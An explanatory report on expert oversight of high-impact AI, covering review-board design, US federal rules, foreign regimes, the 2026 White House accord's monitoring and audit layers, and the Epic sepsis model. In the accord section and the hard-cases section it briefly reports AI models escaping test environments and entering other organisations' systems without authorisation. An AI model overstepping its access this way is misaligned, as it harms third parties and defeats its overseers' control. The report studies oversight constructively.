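# Expert oversight of high-impact AI systems: why organisations establish it and how it is meant to reduce harm

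## What expert oversight of an AI system is

Expert oversight of an AI system means that qualified people outside the team that builds or runs the system examine it and have some way to influence whether and how the organisation uses it. Companies, hospitals, banks, police forces and public agencies all have some form of it. The group responsible may be called an ethics board, a model risk office or an algorithm review panel. In this report, "review body" covers all of these, and "project team" means the people who build, buy or run the system and want to use it.

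*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites two well-known bodies of this kind. Microsoft's AETHER committee advises the company's leadership, and DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee had a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper also cites failures, such as the external AI council that Google closed one week after announcing it, amid resistance to some of its members.

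US federal law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that, given human-defined objectives, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This covers both a program that sorts job applications and a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Experts could not review every system in that range, so organisations tend to reserve expert review for high-impact systems, whose output or behaviour can seriously affect people's rights, safety, health, livelihood or access to services. US federal agencies, for example, must follow a rule requiring independent review of such systems.

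Harm is damage to any of those interests. It often falls on people who never chose the system and may not know that it exists, and "affected people" includes them. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition adopted by Schuett and colleagues. A less likely harm can be more severe. Suppose a faulty program moves one housing applicant in ten a few places down a waiting list and deletes one in two thousand from the list. Being moved down delays an applicant by some weeks, but being deleted can deprive a family of its chance of a home. The family doesn't complain because it believes it is still waiting.

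### One proposal, from submission to withdrawal

An invented case shows the usual sequence. A council has 6,000 households waiting for social housing, and its officers take five weeks to assess a new application. The housing department wants to buy a program that scores each application for need and orders the list by score.

The department first submits the proposal to the council's review body. It sets out what the tool is for, which decisions it will influence, what data it uses, what the vendor's tests found, and what the council would do without it. The last item matters because the five-week delay also hurts people.

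A member of the review staff then assigns the proposal a risk level. A program that forwards emails to the right department would get a one-page check and an answer within days. The ranking tool affects who gets a home, so it gets a full examination.

Four people examine the tool that ranks housing applicants: a statistician, a housing lawyer, a social worker and a tenant who once spent three years on the list. The vendor reports that the tool agrees with housing officers' past decisions 91 per cent of the time. The statistician asks whether those decisions were right, because a tool that copies officers also copies their mistakes. The social worker notices that an applicant's score rises with each earlier contact with council services. Someone who has just fled a violent partner in another town will have had none. The reviewers also run 500 old applications through the tool and find that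 it ranks applicants who need a wheelchair-adapted home, on average, forty places lower than the officers did.

The review body recommends conditional approval, which is permission within stated limits, rather than refusal or full approval. The council may run the tool for six months in one district. The vendor must remove the contact count from the score and correct the ranking of people who need adapted homes. Officers rank each application themselves before they see the tool's ranking, and a senior officer settles any difference between the two. Every applicant gets written reasons and a way to appeal.

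If the head of housing dislikes these terms, the next step depends on the council's rules. The head of housing may decline a recommendation from a body that is only advisory. Some organisations let a named official go ahead regardless, provided they record the decision and the remaining risk under their own name in a record called a risk acceptance.

During the pilot, the department sends the review body monthly figures on how often officers disagreed with the tool, how many applicants appealed, and where applicants who need adapted homes stood on the list. In the fourth month the vendor ships an update. The next figures show those applicants moving down the list again, and the vendor cannot explain why. The review body calls for the tool to be withdrawn, and the council agrees. Officers go back to ranking by hand, which they can do because the pilot kept them in practice. They also reopen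 every application the tool had influenced since the update, which is tedious and unbudgeted work.

### What people confuse it with

The officers who ranked each application before looking at the tool's answer were checking outputs. Many organisations call this "human oversight", or keeping a human in the loop. It is a useful safeguard, but an officer reading one file at a time could not have spotted an average drop of forty places among applicants who need adapted homes. The review body looks at the system as a whole, and its decisions include whether to require checks on individual outputs.

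Testing by the project team comes closer to expert oversight, because reviewers rely heavily on it. The vendor's 91 per cent was a real measurement, but the vendor had chosen what to measure, and the statistician asked a different question. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also separates developers' own testing from independent review. For the most advanced models, the company wants rigorous evaluation by developers, independent assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most consequential risks, with more outside scrutiny as risk grows.

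Oversight requires someone to act on an audit's findings and notice when they are out of date. Even an expert, independent audit can fall short of this, because the auditor leaves after reporting. If the council had paid for an audit in the second month of the pilot, the report would have accurately described a scoring rule that the vendor replaced in the fourth. Review bodies do commission audits, and Schuett and colleagues list this among a board's options, along with hiring a red team (people who attack a system to expose its faults).

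Government regulation rests on law, so a regulator can act against an organisation without its consent. A review body has only the powers that its organisation, or a law requiring the review, has given it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. No company committee has that power over other companies. Regulation and expert review can overlap, however. Under two of the proposals, the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

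### Five choices in designing a review body

The council in the example already had a review body, with members, powers and a budget. Somebody had to choose all of these, and Schuett and colleagues gave an early and unusually systematic account of the choices. When they wrote, in 2023, they regarded a white paper by the consultancy Accenture as the most important earlier work for their purposes, and found it short on both breadth and depth. Their own subject is the ethics board of a company that develops state-of-the-art AI, and they judge each option by how far it could reduce risk. They ask five questions:

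1. Which responsibilities does the board carry, meaning what is it for, and what may and must it do?
2. Is it legally a part of the company or a separate entity?
3. Who are its members?
4. How do they reach a decision, and must the company follow it?
5. Which resources will the company have to provide?

An oversight board could have six responsibilities, which a company can combine. It could advise the company's directors on matters such as research priorities, commercial strategy and partnerships. It could oversee the release of models and the publication of research. It could support individual risk assessments or review the company's overall risk management. It could interpret the company's ethical principles, which are vague until someone applies them to a case. It could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer who has found a serious safety flaw in a model that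 their research lead wants to release anyway.

Each of these jobs can fail under some conditions. Advice to directors reduces risk only if they take risk seriously and are willing to act, because an ethics board can seldom force them to. Reviewing risk management adds little if the company already has an internal audit department (staff who check the company's own controls), and part-time board members may not have time to do it properly. If a company treats its principles mainly as publicity, interpreting them contributes to what critics call ethics washing, the appearance of ethical review without any change in decisions. Supporting risk assessments can make them worse if the board has time only for a quick plausibility check, because other teams may be less thorough once they know the board will also look.

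The answers to the remaining questions determine whether a board can do its jobs. A board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity, either non-profit or for-profit, under contract to it. Whistleblowers will trust a board more if it is independent of management, but a board that belongs to the company or has a contract with it can handle confidential material more easily. The board's membership determines whether it has the right expertise, and its decision-making rules determine whether it can veto or delay a release or only comment on it. The board also needs resources. The council's reviewers found their most important fact because they had 500 old applications and a statistician with the time to run them. Good answers to all five questions should produce what is known in banking as effective challenge, which is critical review by informed people with the incentive, competence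 and influence to get a system changed.

Schuett and colleagues fairly call their work a toolbox. They give reasons for and against each option but do not compare boards by their results, so a company can learn what it has to decide but not which decision prevents the most harm. They also focus on harm to large groups and society as a whole, especially threats to life and physical safety. A council or bank must also consider harm to individual households or borrowers.

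### Where reviewers sit in the White House accord

The 2023 paper treats the decision to deploy a model as a decisive moment for preventing accidents and misuse. By 2026, some of the most alarming incidents were happening before deployment. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

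On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has one page of text and one of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives almost all of its substance. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits".

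The September text contained no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists one by one. Set beside the four layers, they look like this:

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Deadline from December |
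|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
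| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors; ensure that someone fixes any problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls are largely the project team's own work, and expert oversight begins with the people who check them. An internal team knows the systems well and can look every day, but its members are paid by the company whose models they check. An external auditor is more independent but sees less. The directors on the committee have the most authority and, usually, the least direct knowledge. Schuett and colleagues note that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, so they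 need an independent ally inside the company. Under the accord, directors should hear from an internal team and an external auditor as well as from the people who run the controls.

The companies have agreed to have checkers and auditors establish whether controls work as intended, which is a narrower question than the one the council asked. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system catches everything it should without considering whether the company ought to release the model. The companies promised to fix the problems that reviewers find, but none of the four layers gives anyone the power to halt a release.

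The accord is also voluntary, so nobody outside the companies can compel them to keep these promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) add in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. They also quote Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. If Pascal is right, a company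 that sets up its own reviewers still has the same reasons to overrule them.

The December dates make the promises easier to check than undated ones, because by January an outsider should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor. The wording is still loose in places. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. Stan also points out that they have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

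## Which systems count as high-impact

The council's review staff gave the email program a one-page check and the ranking tool a full examination. A large organisation makes that choice hundreds of times. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). If a full examination takes four people one week, examining every use would occupy about 330 reviewers for a year, compared with about 40 for the high-impact uses alone.

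If an organisation defines "high-impact" too narrowly, it lets dangerous systems through unexamined, while too broad a definition delays useful tools and leaves experts too little time to review each system properly. How much review a given risk justifies is a separate calculation, but someone has to sort the systems first, often from a few lines of description.

### The US federal test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued its current test on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), to give the memorandum its title, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

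- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

A system is high-impact only if its output influences a decision that matters to someone. A program that corrects the spelling in a letter refusing a benefit isn't high-impact, because it doesn't influence the refusal, even though the refusal may seriously harm the recipient.

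The wording "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one, so if a housing officer relies equally on a score and an interview, the score still counts. Brookings and others paraphrase this as "the principal basis", which would exclude many more systems.

The memorandum also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, hiring, and detecting fraud against government services. An agency can rebut the presumption if an appropriate official explains in writing to the Chief AI Officer, whom every agency must appoint, why the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer does not have to approve that conclusion first but may reverse it at any time. The presumption is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the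 categories, and that condition already makes up most of the definition of high-impact.

Under the memorandum, a system can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

### What the label brings

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and write an impact assessment. The assessment sets out the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. It must also cover the effects of not using the AI.

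Someone inside the agency who took no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment and records any concerns or gaps. The reviewer cannot stop the system, but the agency must give these comments to the official who signs to accept the risk, so that official cannot later claim to have been unaware of them.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in the system or its setting. It must also train the operators, maintain suitable human oversight, collect feedback from users and the public, and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that does not follow these practices must stop using the system.

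An agency can run a high-impact system without following all of these practices in two cases. First, a Chief AI Officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Second, pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. During a pilot, the agency should still follow the practices where it can and let people opt in or out where possible. The memorandum sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so the council's six-month trial in one district might well qualify, even though people's homes were at stake.

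### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced a memorandum of March 2024 by Shalanda Young, then OMB's director. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and the phrase "a principal basis" was already in both definitions. Much of the rest carried over, with these differences:

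| | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When agencies presume serious impact | The AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity | The AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
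| What the independent reviewer does | Ensures that the system works as intended and that benefits outweigh risks | Identifies concerns or gaps in the impact assessment |
| Notice to people whom the AI's use has harmed | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not among the minimum practices |
| Choosing a human instead | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in exempt pilots, where possible |
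| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |

The new list of uses presumed to be high-impact also omits election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent, which were on the earlier list, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The two memorandums state the waiver test in the same words, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, reads the new test as more permissive.

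The first two rows probably matter most. A tool that ranks job applicants significantly influences who gets hired, even if a manager makes the final decision. In 2024 that influence was enough to trigger the presumption, and only one senior official could lift it. Under the current text, an agency can argue that the decision is based on the manager's judgment rather than the ranking.

### How agencies stood in 2026

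Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI systems meet risk management requirements or switch them off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what its reporters found when they asked 28 agencies about their compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor reported full compliance for its one high-impact use. NASA also had one, and a spokesperson vouched for its guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

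Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies first published those inventories before the deadline, and an outsider can't tell from a blank field whether anyone did the test.

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of uses under the stricter labels rose from 351 to 445, but their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent. Among the uses Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept a stricter label, 32 lost one and eight gained one. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

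Very few agencies have used a waiver. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document-search tool, even though it did not class the tool as high-impact. Reclassifying a system is easier because it removes every requirement at once and, unlike a waiver, does not have to be reported to OMB within 30 days. Around the deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These corrections may have been sensible, since the category was not designed mainly for office assistants, and reviewing them leaves less time to review tools that identify suspects.

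### Canada, South Korea and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019 and revised in June 2025, sorts systems into four impact levels. It applies to federal systems that assist or replace human judgment in administrative decisions about people and businesses. The department answers a published questionnaire about the system, the data and the decision, and the score determines the level. The levels range from Level I, where the effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and lasting.

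Peer review is required from Level II upward. The department must consult at least one qualified source, such as a university researcher, an expert from another government body or a specialist contractor, and publish the review or a plain-language summary. At Level IV, it must consult at least two. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Because there are four levels, a department that slants its answers to get a lower rating may drop only one level and still face some scrutiny, although dropping from Level II to Level I removes the peer review.

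South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies the term "high-impact" to systems run by companies as well as public bodies. A system qualifies if it could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and operates in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan screening and student assessment. The operator decides whether its system qualifies and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its decision. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risk, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records, but they have no general duty to bring in outside reviewers. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposed fines.

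The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines high-risk AI mainly by listing products and uses. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is high-risk when those products need an outside safety assessment. The Act also lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as work performance or reliability. The Act as adopted requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning and register the system.

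For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so a European "high-risk" label does not guarantee expert oversight. The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Classifying a model by what it can do

All of these tests classify a system by its use. A frontier model has no single use when its developer finishes training it, and the same model may later write poems and search for security flaws in a bank's network. Developers therefore also classify models by capability. A capability threshold describes an ability dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, such as being able to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests the model for that ability and, if the model has crossed the threshold, must have the safeguards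 in place before proceeding.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, follows this pattern, as do OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The tests are not always conclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it applied its stricter protections because it could no longer rule that out.

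Lawmakers have tended to identify high-impact systems by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10^26 to define frontier models. Developers can calculate this number before testing a model, but it is a crude guide to the model's ability because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

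Capability thresholds also miss most of the harms that concern a council or a hospital. For example, a simple scoring formula can cause a family to lose their place on a housing list, even though it could not help anyone build a weapon.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agency uses a program to score job applicants, and staff follow the score 97 times in 100. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, addressed such tools in August 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). He calls the inquiry into whether a score is a principal basis for a decision "functional, not formal". If an official reads the application, reaches an independent judgment and can justify it from the record, the score is generally not a principal basis. If officials in practice ratify the score without doing this,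 the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

Staff who agree with the score 97 per cent of the time might have reached the same answers without it, so the agreement rate does not show which of these is happening. The agency could find out by hiding the score from some of them. If staff who can't see the score agree with it on 850 of 1,000 similar applicants, and staff who can see it agree on 970, the score is changing about 120 decisions in every 1,000. Without a comparison like this, the agency is guessing whether its system counts as high-impact.

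Kupor's conditions are stricter than critics sometimes allow, but meeting them reduces the time savings that justify buying the tool. Reviewing the whole application saves an official little time, so one who saves a lot has probably not done it. Staff shortages make that more likely, according to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, which clearly affects who gets the job, and still escape the safeguards. Slow hiring is a real problem for OPM, though. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average federal hire at 87 days and faults agencies for reading the high-impact standard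 too cautiously. The Canadian wording is easier to apply here, because a score that staff consult is plainly assisting them. In Europe, scoring applicants would normally count as profiling, so the exemption would not be available.

The scheduling tool is harder to recognise as high-impact. At a hypothetical clinic, patients wait 30 days for an appointment. A new program predicts which patients will miss their appointments and gives them the least convenient slots or double-booked ones. The average wait falls to 24 days, but one patient in ten now waits 51 days while the others wait 21. Nobody at the clinic decided to make those patients wait longer, and the team that bought the program would naturally describe it as office administration.

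OMB's memorandum says AI can cause harm while it "performs a background task or silently declines to take an action". But appointment booking is not among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, so the system's status depends on whether the extra 30 days of waiting significantly affect health or access to care. They certainly could for a patient with a suspicious lump, though they may not for one with a rash. The European list includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary booking. South Korea's broader health-care category comes closer to covering it. Under any of these rules, whoever classifies the system needs to see how long the worst-off patients wait, because the average hides this.

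A general chatbot is also hard to classify when people use it for emotional support. Its owner may have approved it for drafting letters. A person who confides in it acts on its replies alone, so its output isn't the basis for an official decision. The 2024 memorandum named mental health in its definition of safety-impacting AI and presumed that AI used to detect or prevent mental-health problems was safety-impacting. The current memorandum refers to health and safety in general. The European high-risk list depends largely on the provider's intended purpose, and a provider can truthfully say that it intended a general assistant. Capability thresholds for weapons and hacking don't cover emotional support either. An organisation can identify this use as high-impact only if it classifies likely uses as well as approved ones, and reviews the classification when people start using the system differently.

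The last case is a powerful model that only its developer's own staff use. It makes no decisions about applicants or patients, and M-25-21 does not apply to private companies. The EU's Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Yet the Claude models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 did so from test environments. A capability threshold can cover an internal model if the safeguards take effect during development and not just at release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

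### When the project team chooses the label

In most of these schemes, the people who want to use a system are the first to classify it. They know it best, but they also know that a high-impact label brings months of testing and paperwork that they would otherwise avoid. Even an honest team can get the label wrong, because the label depends on how the team describes its tool, and a team that thinks of its tool as a helper will describe it that way.

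For example, the Small Business Administration was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses in April 2026. In September its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, pointed to a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers told the inspector general that it was not high-impact, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both fraud detection and loans. The agency had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so only the managers had judged the pilot before the inspector general's review. The agency has since agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

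At the Department of Health and Human Services, two of nearly 450 listed uses were high-impact, less than 1 per cent. The share was 23 per cent at Homeland Security, 36 per cent at Justice and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* gives a troubling example, though it does not conclude that the department misclassified anything. In 2024 the department listed as safety-impacting a tool that would help to clear a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which reports to handle first. The department determined that the tool in a very similar entry for 2025 was not high-impact. That entry includes extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but nothing about priorities. A reader of the inventory cannot tell whether the tool changed or only its description did, and Anex-Ries complains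 that the published justification is only two sentences long.

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies across the government placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". According to FedScoop, Customs and Border Protection later moved a mobile identity tool for travellers into this category without stating a reason. A critique in Just Security had already faulted Homeland Security for designating systems too narrowly under the earlier 2024 memorandum.

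Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the term "principal basis" confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many harmless tools, so an organisation that adopted it would need a quick first check, like the council's one-page form, to screen most of them out.

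However an organisation words its definition, reviewers outside the project team should decide whether a system is high-impact, as the council's review staff did. They should also check what a random sample of the systems labelled low-impact actually do. They need purchasing records as well as the inventory, because the loan-fraud pilot was not in the inventory.

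## The argument for expert review, premise by premise

Expert review costs money and delays systems that might help people. An organisation that pays for it in order to prevent harm is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. Project teams miss or discount some of the harms their systems could cause.
2. Some of those harms are severe, widespread or hard to reverse, so it is better to prevent them than to repair the damage.
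3. Experts from outside the team can detect enough of them in time.
4. The experts' findings change what the organisation does.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of review, including the benefits people lose while a useful system waits or never arrives.

Suppose a hospital group considers 200 AI tools over several years. The project teams have overlooked some harm in 40 of them, and in ten of those 40 the harm is serious and hard to undo. Reviewers find five of the ten before launch and managers act on three, so the group has paid for 200 reviews that prevented three serious harms.

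The argument fails if any one premise is false. If the teams had overlooked nothing, the reviewers would have had nothing to find. If all 40 harms had been slight and easy to correct, the group could have waited for complaints and fixed each fault as it turned up. If the reviewers had found none of the ten, or managers had ignored every finding, all ten would have happened anyway. And if the reviews delayed good tools for months, patients may have lost more from the wait than they gained from avoiding the three harms.

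The premises don't hold for every system. The second is false of the council's email program, because a misdirected email delays somebody by only a day or two. A model that hospitals use to predict sepsis is a much better candidate for review, and researchers have studied it closely enough to show what its developers overlooked.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It can be hard to recognise early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

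More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' record-keeping software. Epic offers them a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration, and that no formal system existed to monitor its performance across hospitals.

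Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model at their own hospital. They used the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 to identify which patients had developed sepsis, then compared this with the model's earlier scores. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, about 7 per cent of the total. The model's accuracy was 0.63. At the alert threshold, it missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, even though it produced alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

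Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do first. The objection about the threshold is weak. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), the hospital's operations committee had chosen that threshold for its real alerts, and it was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and it would not have changed the figure of 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account.

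Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model had flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. But roughly 860 patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model flagged only about one in five of the people who most needed it.

The model does not necessarily harm the patients it misses. Staff gave timely antibiotics to about 60 per cent of them, and a hospital without the model would have had no alerts. The model makes a patient worse off if staff are reassured by the absence of an alert, if false alarms draw them away from someone sicker, or if the hospital would otherwise have used a better tool. Nobody has counted how often any of these happened.

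### What the developers overlooked

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the difference between the two accuracy figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice and when. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

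Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's accuracy was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment. At that hospital, the model's scores added almost nothing to what doctors already suspected about sepsis.

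Epic had tested the model on plenty of data, and Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on a definition of little use to patients or hospitals. Someone who treats sepsis could have asked the more useful question of whether staff learn anything new from an alert. A competent team overlooked something important because its knowledge was narrow, which supports the first premise in a fairly modest form.

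Other teams miss harms for other reasons. People planning a project tend to be too optimistic about how it will go, even when their earlier projects ran late. Competition can also make a risk look more acceptable. Schuett and colleagues cite Google, which, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, reportedly planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take. They add that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most. A team may see a harm but discount it because someone else will bear it, as the clinic could with the patients its scheduling program kept waiting.

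Staff who notice a problem may not mention it. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI at work, nearly all of them at large technology companies. Only eight had this work in their job descriptions. The interviewees described colleagues who were unaware of responsible AI or could not see how it applied to their own product. The paper also draws on earlier research into the "moral mum effect", employees' reluctance to raise ethical objections because doing so sounds like an accusation. Employees with low status are especially reluctant. These accounts show how a company can launch a product even though someone there has seen a harm, but they don't establish how common these attitudes are, because all the interviewees were advocates.

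### How far the damage spreads, and how slowly it ends

The second premise is easy to accept for sepsis, because a few hours' delay can be fatal and can't be undone. The model's wide use made the problem larger, since hundreds of hospitals installed software with Epic's definition of sepsis, whereas one doctor's mistaken idea of it harms only that doctor's patients.

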